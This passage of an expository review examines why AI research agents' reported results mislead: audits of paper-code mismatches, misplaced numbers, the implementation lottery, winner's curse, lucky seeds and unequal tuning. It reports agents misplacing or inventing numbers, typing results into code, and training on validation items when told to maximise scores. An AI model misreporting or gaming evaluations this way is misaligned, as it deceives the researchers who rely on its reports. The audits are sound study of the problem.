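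Their audit also shows that a reproducible score can come from a different method than the one the paper describes. For DeepScientist, another of the systems, the auditors reproduced 11 of 12 reported scores by rerunning the code, but only 5 of 15 papers described the method that the code implemented. *Beyond the Text* likewise reports eight projects whose numbers could be reproduced although the code did not match the claims.

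Someone who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice mismatches between it and its files. An automatic reviewer given only the text scored Claude Code's papers in Zhang and colleagues' study at 5.45 on average, about the same as human submissions to ICLR (5.42). Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its files and found mismatches in 31% of the papers.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

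The high failure rates in *Into the Unknown* are partly due to a strict rule. Each paper had to meet about 18 integrity criteria on average, and failing one meant failing overall. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the individual verdicts and found that about 20% were failures, most often because the paper did not match the work. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. Papers failed the criteria for obvious cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, about 1% of the time.

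GPT-6 Astra was the judge in that benchmark and also the agent with the best record, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, compared with 6 for the original judge, but both rated OpenAI's agents as the most reliable. The ranking of companies is therefore better supported than any single pass rate.

They then traced individual numbers from 18 papers to the agents' files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or measure. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misplaced in this way. Some of the rest may be invented, and others may come from calculations that the agent never saved.

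A misplaced number can mislead someone judging an idea as much as an invented one. In one paper, the accuracy reported for the new method was the baseline's. In another, a number reported as an average over three seeds was a single seed's result or a different error measure. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted about nine in ten of the unsupported numbers.

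None of these audits applied the same checks to human projects, so they cannot show that agents are less reliable than people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automatic check of human-written psychology papers that found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of them. That check looked only for numbers that contradicted each other within a paper, because the files behind human papers are often unavailable.

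## One idea, many possible programs

Even when the code implements an idea faithfully and the results are reported honestly, a score measures only one of the many programs that could implement the idea. A research agent usually writes a single program for an idea, then builds on the idea or drops it depending on the score. Ning and colleagues call the variation between programs for the same idea the implementation lottery.

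One idea was to give a classifier extra inputs, made by multiplying pairs of columns in a data table. A language model wrote three programs from the same description. On 231 test items, the baseline got 216 right and the programs got 221, 217 and 212. An agent would probably have pursued the idea if it had happened to write the best program, and dropped it if it had written the worst. The worst program also used a lower learning rate, so part of the spread comes from tuning.

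### How the audit worked

To measure the lottery, Ning and colleagues had a language model write a card for each idea, listing what every program must do and which choices the programmer may make. They finalized the cards before any coding began. Separate model sessions then made 3,048 attempts to turn a card into a program, across 31 tasks. Each task was to predict a category from a table of numbers. The baseline was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

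The main comparison covers 18 of the tasks, with four cards for each. The ideas are to stop training once validation results no longer improve, filter out some columns, transform the columns so that they are uncorrelated (whitening), and replace the trees with a different classifier, a support vector machine. The model writes the code in two ways. In "bounded" execution, it gets at most four calls and two repairs. In "agentic" execution, it reads and edits the files itself, typically over 11 turns.

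Ning and colleagues split each task's data into ten parts. They trained five programs per card on eight parts and scored them on a ninth, the selection set. They used these scores to choose the winning idea and which of its programs to keep. For the final test, they trained on nine parts and scored on the tenth. They also ran the same final test on twelve fresh programs per card, with three seeds each, to estimate how the idea would perform if someone implemented it again. They fixed all choices of ideas and programs before running the new final tests.

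### Reusing the code or implementing the idea again

A laboratory with a winning idea can keep the winning program or write new code to implement the idea, perhaps for a different system. The table shows the average gain when the idea is chosen by averaging each card's five selection scores. Gains are in accuracy points and include the penalties for crashes and unfaithful code.

| Average gain over the baseline | Bounded | Agentic |
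|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the selection set | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on the final test | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on the final test | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Some drop from the first row to the second is normal for any program chosen for its high score, and here it is within the margin of error. The drop from the second row to the third is the gain from keeping the code, which is 0.38 points for bounded execution (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for agentic execution (0.05 to 1.12).

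Luck on the selection set cannot by itself explain this premium, because both kinds of program were scored on the same final test, which used other data. Some programs were better than others for the same idea. Those that scored above their card's average on the selection set also tended to do so on the final test, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. It therefore makes sense to reuse the code, but not to credit the idea with the whole 0.48 or 0.80 points. By the point estimates, 78% of the bounded gain and 56% of the agentic gain came from the particular program. These shares are uncertain because the confidence intervals for the selected programs' gains over the baseline include zero.

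The premium was also spread unevenly across tasks. The median task had a premium of only 0.03 points in bounded execution and 0.02 in agentic execution. When Ning and colleagues counted only faithful programs, one task, CNAE-9, supplied 97% of the agentic total. Without it, the average premium falls from 0.33 points to 0.01. CNAE-9 has 108 test items, so its premium of 5.7 points amounts to about six items. The bounded result also depends on one task, though less heavily, and falls from 0.29 to 0.08 without it. A selected program can occasionally be much better than a fresh one, but on a typical task of this kind the choice makes little difference.

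### Whether several programs per idea lead to better choices

In their four primary tests, Ning and colleagues found no benefit from having an agent judge each idea by the average of several programs, although averaging should help it choose the right idea if programs for the same idea vary. They measured the loss from each way of choosing, which is how far the chosen idea's fresh programs fell short of those for the best of the four ideas.

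| Loss in accuracy points | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| One program per idea | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Average of five programs | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.31) |
| Highest of three programs | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average of three programs | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Difference (95% interval) | −0.14 (−0.59 to 0.29) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.44) |

After correction for the number of tests, the lowest p-value was 0.56. One program per idea did exactly as well as five on 8 of the 18 tasks in bounded execution and on 11 in agentic execution.

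The main reason is probably that the ideas differed much more than the programs did. Differences between ideas accounted for 83% of the variance within a task in bounded execution and 91% in agentic execution. In one whitening example, the baseline got 146 of 160 test items right, while ten of the twelve fresh programs got 140 and the other two got 138, so any of the twelve would have led an agent to drop the idea.

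How often the lottery changes a decision depends on how close the ideas are and how noisy their scores are. If someone writes J programs for an idea and runs each with K seeds, the variance of the idea's average score is

variance = σ_M² / J + σ_R² / (J × K)

Here σ_M² is the variance between programs and σ_R² is the variance between seeds. Running more seeds shrinks only the second term. For bounded execution, Ning and colleagues estimate σ_M² at 1.367 and σ_R² at 0.211, in squared accuracy points. With one program and one seed, an idea's score therefore has a variance of 1.578, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

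If the true gap between two ideas is Δ, the chance of picking the worse one is Φ(−Δ / s). Here s² is the sum of the two variances, and Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The next table applies this formula to the bounded estimates, with one seed per program.

| True gap between two ideas | Wrong choice, one program each | Wrong choice, five programs each | Average points saved by using five |
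|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 26% | 0.06 |
| 1.7 | 17% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 4.0 | 1% | Almost never | 0.05 |

Mistakes are common but make little difference when the ideas are close, and one program is enough when they are far apart. Averaging helps most when the gap is near 1.7, where it saves about a quarter of a point. The confidence interval for this comparison in bounded execution extends about 0.4 points to either side, so the experiment could easily have missed a quarter-point benefit. The null result therefore rules out only a large advantage from averaging on these tasks.

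A simpler precaution was to let the system keep the baseline if no idea scored above it. This reduced the share of tasks on which it adopted a harmful idea from 33% to 17% in bounded execution and from 22% to 11% in agentic execution. But it also led the system to reject a helpful idea on 28% and 17% of tasks, respectively.

### New programs or new seeds

Suppose writing and checking a program costs c_M and each run costs c_R. The total budget is then J × (c_M + K × c_R), and the number of seeds per program that gives the most precise estimate of an idea's quality is

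K* = (σ_R / σ_M) × √(c_M / c_R)

In bounded execution, a program took about 35 seconds to write and check for faithfulness, and a run took about 14 seconds. Putting these times and the two variances into the formula gives K* = 0.63. Each program needs at least one seed, so the best choice is one seed per program and as many programs as time allows. The table compares three ways to use about 920 seconds, the time needed for the study's twelve programs with three seeds each.

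| Programs | Seeds per program | Variance of the average | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1.370 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.120 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.30 |

Running one program with 64 seeds gives a very precise estimate of how good that program is, which is useful to someone who plans to reuse the program. But it provides little information about the idea, because adding seeds does not reduce σ_M².

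A second seed per program is worthwhile only when c_M / c_R exceeds 2σ_M² / σ_R². That threshold is about 13 in bounded execution, where a program cost 2.6 times as much as a run, and 9.5 in agentic execution, where it cost 3.7 times as much. In language-model research, training often takes far longer than writing the code, so a new program with its own seed costs little more than another run of an old one. The case for new programs is then even stronger, provided that they are faithful and that coding does cost little.

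Another way to reduce the number of programs is to write one for each idea and then four more for each of the two leading ideas. With four ideas, this takes 12 programs instead of 20. Ning and colleagues simulated this approach on their existing data after seeing the results. In agentic execution, the loss was 0.32 points, between the 0.41 for one program per idea and the 0.27 for five. In bounded execution, all three approaches were within 0.03 points of one another.

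### Why three seeds often gave the same score

Depending on the stage of the study and the way of writing code, 69% to 83% of the programs that completed all their runs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. Many of these programs involved little or no randomness, so a new seed mostly repeated the same calculation. The bounded results in the main comparison show how much this depends on the idea.

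| Idea | Variance between programs | Variance between seeds | Programs with three equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | 0.00 | 0.84 | 45 of 207 |
| Filter columns | 0.65 | 0.004 | 200 of 212 |
| Whiten columns | 4.48 | 0.004 | 188 of 200 |
| Support vector machine | 0.57 | 0.00 | 214 of 214 |

The seed matters for early stopping because the method can set aside a random part of the training data to decide when to stop. Extra seeds are therefore useful for this idea, while extra programs add little beyond the runs that come with them. For whitening, extra programs are more useful than extra seeds. Even when an agent reports three identical scores for a whitening program, another faithful program could easily score two points higher or lower, so the result may be less reliable than it looks.

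Equal accuracy does not prove that the seed had no effect. Two runs can get different items wrong and still have the same accuracy, especially on a small test set, and the smallest one here had 53 items.

### Limits of the audit

These are small tasks that run on an ordinary processor, and on six of the 18 the baseline was already at least 98.8% accurate, which leaves little room for ideas to help. The variances may be very different for neural networks, so the formula is more likely to apply to other research than the numbers are. The four ideas per task also came from very different families. An agent choosing between several variants of one method would see smaller gaps between them and probably choose wrongly more often.

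In the main comparison, one small model, DeepSeek Flash, wrote the cards and the code and also judged whether the code was faithful. Its verdicts under two differently worded prompts matched on 98% of the new bounded programs and 99% of the agentic ones, but one model can make the same mistakes under both prompts. The two prompts caught all 288 planted failures, which were fairly easy to spot because each was either an empty change or code for a different idea.

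Less obvious problems went undetected. One program passed under both prompts even though it crashed because one of its functions had the wrong form. Another passed as faithful but stopped its calculation after 300 steps, before reaching a solution. It scored 17% on a gesture recognition task, while two other programs for the same idea scored 56%. The card allowed the programmer to limit the number of steps, so it is debatable whether this was a bad implementation of the idea or a bug.

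Ning and colleagues planned the main comparison after seeing results from an earlier stage, which used 12 of the 18 tasks and the same final test data. They wrote down the primary tests and the comparison of selected with fresh code before the new final results came in, but added the analyses of seeds, costs and individual tasks afterwards.

### When many analysts get the same data

Social scientists have studied a similar problem by giving many researchers the same data and hypothesis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached 89 conclusions, since some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with the data in 12. The 107 common decisions recorded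 in the study, along with the teams' expertise and beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variance in the numerical results.

Most questions may be less open than that one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts retested one claim. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, the opposite conclusion in 2%, and found no effect or no clear result in the rest. Only 34% of their estimates were nearly the same size as the original.

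In the audit, held-out data can show that one program predicts better than another, but there is no known correct answer for the effect of immigration. Analysts may also disagree because they measure different things, while every program in the audit faced the same test.

AI agents make such studies much cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran four language models 4,946 times on three datasets. The agents were told exactly which quantity to estimate, and a separate AI auditor checked each analysis. About two-thirds of the analyses passed, but even these disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Agents encouraged to search for supporting results found support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest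 effect. An agent told to make its own idea succeed could presumably bias a test of that idea in the same way.

One choice sometimes explains almost all of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six hypotheses to test. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in results. But for another hypothesis, the most influential choice explained only 14%.

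Their results also suggest that the audit could understate how much programs vary because it relied on one model. Twelve programs from one model may agree more closely than programs from twelve different programmers would. To measure market efficiency, all the Claude Opus agents used one kind of statistic, while 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used another. None of the 150 agents chose a method that 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have steered them away from it.

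In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) compared the disagreement between analyses with the sampling error of a single analysis. Their agents produced 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed an AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned about 2.8 times the width of the average 95% confidence interval. The researchers had given the agents opposing beliefs about immigration, partly to make them explore more widely, so the ratio would probably be smaller without those instructions. Still, a narrow error bar around one analysis can mislead in the same way as three equal scores from one program.

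A more detailed description may reduce the variation. Bertran and colleagues had agents repeat one human team's analysis from an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents were given the team's documented method and could depart from it where they saw good reason, but their estimates clustered around the team's own. Similarly, if the card for a research idea fixed more of the choices, the idea's score would depend less on who writes the code, but it would apply to a narrower version of the idea.

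## Why the best of many runs looks better than it is

A research agent that tests 80 ideas will usually report the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high because luck partly determines which idea ranks first. This effect, known as the winner's curse, occurs even if every program faithfully implements its idea and every measurement is unbiased.

### How luck gets into the winning score

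Each idea's measured gain has two parts:

measured gain = true gain + noise

Noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the measured gain of an idea chosen in advance is right on average. When the top scorer is chosen afterwards, it has usually come first partly because it is good and partly because noise raised its score, so its measured gain is too high on average.

Suppose none of the 80 ideas has any effect, and the noise in their measured gains follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 80 draws from that curve is, on average, about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best idea would appear to gain about 2.43 × 0.5 = 1.2 points.

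Now suppose the true gains also vary, around an average of zero and with a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points, and the best idea appears to gain 2.43 × 0.71 = 1.7 points. True gains and noise vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and the idea's true gain is about 0.86 points.

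If the two spreads differ, the true part of the lead is given by the shrinkage ratio:

shrinkage ratio = variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + variance of noise)

expected true gain = average gain + shrinkage ratio × (measured gain − average gain)

The second formula assumes bell curves. It pulls a measured gain towards the average gain of all the ideas, so its result also depends on that average, as the last row of the table shows.

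| True gains of the 80 ideas | Best appears to gain | Best truly gains |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average 0, spread 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Average −1, spread 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

If most ideas lower performance, as the algorithmic ideas of Si and colleagues did on average, the idea with the best score can look like an improvement even when it is slightly worse than the baseline.

The classic paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decisions in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out somewhat worse than estimated. Breeders use the same ratio to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep.

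The arithmetic can also show that a result is too large to be luck. Claude-4.5-Opus proposed 800 changes to Si and colleagues' language-model program, and the best one lowered the loss by 0.114. If no change had any effect and the seed noise were 0.0082 (the estimate borrowed earlier from another set-up), the best of 800 would appear to lower the loss by only about 0.026. But the best algorithmic idea in that search beat the best settings change by 0.006, less than the noise of a single run.

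### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many agents work in a loop, where they make a change, keep it if the score improves, and build on it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how far such a loop's own scores can be trusted.

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a small Qwen model improves its own instruction, which starts as one sentence such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model is given the current instruction and four mistakes made with it, and writes four new versions. A program scores them on a selection set that stays the same throughout, and the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items.

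Their statistical model splits the noise in two:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

All four candidates compete with the same current instruction on the same items. If that instruction does unusually badly on those items, all four measured gains are too high by the same amount. This shared error can't change which candidate comes first, but it can decide whether the winner replaces the current instruction. If s is the spread of the true gains and e the spread of the candidates' own errors, the best of K candidates overstates its gain on a fresh selection set by an average of

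overstatement = (1 − s² / (s² + e²)) × √(s² + e²) × c_K

where c_K is the constant from the best-of-N formula, 1.03 for four candidates. Take s as 7 points, about what Hu and Tang measured for several loops, and assume that e is 6 points with 16 items. The overstatement is then about 4 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to 0.3.

Keeping only candidates with a positive measured gain makes the bias worse when most proposals are harmful. A candidate that is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the noise still shows a positive measured gain about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain is half a standard deviation on average.

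Most proposed rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite often helped, since one-sentence instructions are easy to improve. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the model and task, were better than the instruction they were meant to replace.

For the main test, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses in advance and ran each setting with eight seeds. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In the table, "excess" is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, in points.

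| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The prediction that a larger selection set would also lead to better instructions held on TREC but not on GSM8K. An earlier exploratory run had suggested that loops with 16 items make the model worse on Banking77, but this did not replicate.

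The problem also appears in GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that Hu and Tang ran with newer Qwen models. With 16 validation items, GEPA improved by 38.8 points on TREC by its own scores, but by only 19.2 on held-out data. On Banking77, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. An inflated score doesn't mean that the search failed, however. GEPA found equally good instructions with 16 and with 256 items, partly because the smaller set left time for about ten times as much search.

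### Why stricter rules did not help

One way to keep a loop from accepting too many lucky changes is to make acceptance harder. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules. The first required the winner to pass a significance test against the current instruction. The second picked the winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot experiment to estimate how good or bad proposals usually are, and raised the required gain accordingly.

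With 16 items, none of the alternative rules beat simple acceptance over whole runs. On average, the rule based on the pilot ended 2.1 points lower (p = 0.06) and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points lower (p = 0.19). Neither difference is significant, but the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about 3 points from the pilot rule. The significance test lowered the final score by 7.4 and 12.3 points on the two TREC settings.

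The counts of accepted changes help explain this. Over 32 runs with 16 items, simple acceptance made 69 changes, and only 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. The significance test made three changes in total across the same runs. It avoided the harmful changes but also missed most of the good ones.

Reusing the selection set may also make simple acceptance stricter than it looks, because once a lucky instruction is accepted, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items. With 16 items, changes accepted at this stage overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model with fresh items. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, but their experiment did not isolate it.

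These loops rewrote instructions for models with at most a few billion parameters. No one has repeated the comparison of acceptance rules on agents that write research code, where each test can take hours and has another source of noise.

### Lucky seeds

Even a large selection set doesn't remove the effect of a lucky random seed in training. A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, including on new data. Someone who only wants to use that model should keep it, but training another by the same method will probably produce a worse one, so the lucky score overstates how good the method is.

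*Auto-FL-Research* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens in an agent's search. The agent worked on federated learning, in which groups such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. It tried up to 100 candidates on each of 11 tasks, running each candidate once. The researchers then reran each winner and its baseline with five seeds.

The gains held up on nine tasks. On TCGA-BRCA, a breast cancer task, the best score during the search was 0.843, but the winner averaged 0.808 in the reruns, compared with 0.807 for the baseline. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the winner did very slightly worse than the baseline. On Camelyon16, a tissue-slide task, one candidate scored 0.834 in a single run but averaged 0.738 over five seeds. Another averaged 0.794, so choosing by the best single run would have picked the worse method.

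Rerunning a winner with new seeds does not show whether it was lucky with the test data, because the reruns use the same data as the search. Roth and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on two tasks, choosing a candidate on one part of the evaluation data and testing it on the rest. On one task, a gain of 0.030 remained. On the other, Heart Disease, the apparent gain was a false positive, even though the winner of the main search on that task had easily passed its five-seed rerun. The candidate in this check was chosen on less data, so the check does not overturn the main result, but it shows that luck with seeds and luck with test data need separate tests.

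In a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, the choice of data examples caused more variance than the starting weights did. A comparison that varies only the starting weights therefore misses the larger source of variance.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a seed check into the research process. Their agent tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In one task, the spacecraft must dock while avoiding a forbidden zone, and a lower score is better. They trained the baseline with ten seeds, which gave an average of 8.45 and a standard deviation of 1.55. They credit a new configuration only if its average over fresh seeds is better than the baseline's by at least two of these standard deviations and every run is safe.

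The agent's best single run scored 0.33, where lower is better. With ten new seeds, that configuration averaged 0.61, while a wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so the wider network became the official result. Either would have beaten the baseline easily, but the repeated runs mattered for choosing between them.

The two-standard-deviation rule is stricter than it sounds. If the baseline and the candidate each have ten runs and vary equally, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. The rule would reject a gain of one standard deviation, even though that is more than twice the standard error. This is harmless when gains are as large as these, but in language-model training, where many useful changes are about the size of the seed noise, the rule would reject many real improvements.

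### Choosing the final candidate

Selection also happens at the end of a search, when an agent chooses which of its programs to submit, and within a single training run, when someone keeps the best of several saved versions of a model (checkpoints). Si and colleagues, for example, report each method's mathematics score from its best checkpoint. With ten independent measurements, each with 1 point of noise, the highest would be about 1.5 points too high. Real checkpoints share much of their training and are tested on the same problems, so the excess is probably smaller, and the baseline's score is inflated in the same way.

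Some benchmarks even use the test set to choose which run to report. *FML-bench* (2025) runs each agent three times and keeps the result with the best test score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this protocol favors agents whose results vary a lot.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance agents lose by choosing their final program by validation score. The agents spent 24 hours on each of 22 data-science competitions from MLE-bench and submitted the program with the best validation score. The best agent won a medal in 47.7% of its attempts. If the agents had instead submitted whichever of their programs had the best test score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. For two of the three main agents, that change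 alone would have closed the whole gap with agents that saw test scores during the search.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could gain, because an agent cannot legitimately choose by test score and the test set is itself noisy. Toledo and colleagues also counted the best test result among each agent's top three programs by validation score, which recovered about 10 points. That result benefits from luck too, because it requires scoring three programs on the test set.

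The NeurIPS 2025 paper calls this gap overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, points to a different cause. The earlier agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a program could win because its split was easy or because a bug gave it a perfect score.

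In the new system, separate software scores every program on the same hidden validation data. Across 30 competitions, the version in which agents scored themselves placed better than 56.8% of competitors on average after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. The new system placed better than 71.8% and 76.0%. Choosing the final program on the data used throughout the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, so reusing the data did little harm here. However, the new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fixing the split from the effect of hiding the answers.

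### When reuse does little harm

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a selection set can remain useful after heavy reuse. Claude agents improved models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, and received only a score after each attempt. On all eight, performance on held-out data rose along with the validation score, with no sign of overfitting.

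The size of the selection sets explains much of the contrast with Hu and Tang. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 11 points with 16 items, 3 points with 256 and 0.6 points with 5,000. The smallest sets in this experiment had 5,000 items.

A second reason is that the agents' successful methods were simple. A fresh agent, given no validation data and only a description of the method in at most 32 word fragments, matched the original to within 5% on 38 of 41 improvements. A description that short can contain little information specific to individual validation items.

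The researchers also tested telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best, which limits how far the search can adapt to the data. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the seventh improvement, so the last winner is one of at most 14 million models. The best-of-N constant grows so slowly that even for a pool of this size it is only a little over 5. For a set of 5,000 items, the measured accuracy is mathematically guaranteed to be within 4.7 points of the true accuracy, and the observed differences were below 2 points. The agents did at least as well with yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

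The protection depends on hiding the validation items from the agents. When the agents could read the items and were told to maximise the score by any means, some trained directly on them. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 recorded improvements.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds takes little compute compared with the search. Five reruns each of the winner and the baseline add ten runs to the 100 that Auto-FL-Research used on a task. The new average must exclude the original winning run, because luck in that run helped the idea get selected.

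Reruns at the end correct the reported gain, but they can't recover a better idea that lost in the first round. Catching such ideas requires running every idea several times, which leaves fewer runs for testing additional ideas. The next table continues the example in which true gains and noise both have a spread of 0.5 points.

| Ideas | Runs per idea | Total runs | Best appears to gain | Best truly gains |
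|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 1.7 | 0.86 |
| 320 | 1 | 320 | 2.1 | 1.03 |
| 80 | 4 | 320 | 1.4 | 1.09 |

Testing 320 ideas once each produces the highest score, but testing 80 ideas four times each selects a slightly better idea. If two laboratories each used one of these methods, someone who compared their best reported scores would prefer the laboratory with the slightly worse idea.

Scoring on data that played no part in the search removes the bias that comes from the choice of test items. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection items, scoring only the first and the latest instruction on extra "audit" items. A run's normal budget was 1,280 evaluations. The average true gain was 6.2 points.

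| How the gain is estimated | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's scores, shrunk by an estimated ratio | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 audit items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 audit items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 audit items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Auditing with 64 items removes the bias and uses a tenth of the budget, but the typical error is still almost as large as the average gain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items. When labelled data is scarce, holding some back also leaves less for training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of theirs, half for the search and half for the final choice. An audit set is also no longer untouched once someone uses its results to decide what to try next.

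Reporting how many ideas an agent tried takes almost no effort and helps readers judge whether the best result could be luck. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 80 useless ideas would show a gain of about 1.2 points on average, but the best of five would show only about 0.6. The count should include abandoned attempts, and it is most useful with an estimate of the noise. Near-duplicates should count for less because they are not independent.

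A reader can use the number of ideas tested to set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false success among 80 useless ideas at about 5%, a measured gain has to exceed 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for a single idea. The stricter threshold also rejects more good ideas. An idea with a true gain of 1 point would pass the lower threshold 64% of the time and the higher one only 11%.

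## Whether the gain comes from the idea or from tuning

New seeds and held-out data can show that a gain is real, but not what caused it. If a researcher tries 80 settings for a new method and only 5 for the baseline, the new method will probably win even if its idea does nothing. Suppose that the losses of different settings follow the same bell curve for both methods, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-of-N formula implies that the best of 80 settings should have a loss 0.0243 below the average, and the best of 5 only 0.0116 below it. The new method then leads by about 0.013, and because its chosen settings are better, the lead will persist in reruns and on fresh test data.

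Human researchers also mistake gains from tuning for gains from a new idea. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimisers for training language models and measured their gains over AdamW, the usual choice. Most of the speed-ups claimed in earlier papers disappeared when the optimisers were tuned fairly. The best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 1.2 billion weights.

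### Tuning the baseline equally

The remedy is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. These invented losses show how much the result of the comparison can depend on that tuning.

| | Baseline's usual settings | Best settings found in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.255 | 3.243 |
| New method | 3.262 | 3.240 |

The tuned new method beats the untuned baseline by 0.015. If both get 20 tuning tries, the gain shrinks to 0.003. If both run with the baseline's usual settings, the new method looks harmful. This last comparison favors the baseline even though both methods use the same settings, because those settings were chosen to suit the baseline.

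*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns of both errors and lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline needs, from the learning rate to the batch size. Trying every combination of just three values for each of nine settings would take 19,683 training runs, so researchers take shortcuts. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of GPU time, and still tuned settings on shorter runs before reusing them for longer ones. This is risky, since *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that the ranking of optimisers often changes during training.

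Equal tuning budgets are also hard to define. Giving each method the same number of tries favors the one with fewer settings, while giving each the same computing time favors the one with shorter runs. An established baseline may also have had years of uncounted tuning by other people.

The error can also go against the new idea, because agents often tune too little. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added explicit advice on tuning to the instructions of the research agent AIDE. AIDE's scores improved on 7 of 9 data-science competitions, mostly those where it had been weak.

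### Removing one part at a time

An ablation tests a part of a finished system by removing it and measuring how much the score drops. This works well when the parts contribute independently. If either of two parts could produce the whole gain alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing every combination of ten parts would take 1,024 versions. Each version would also need its own tuning, since settings chosen for the full system may not suit a reduced one.

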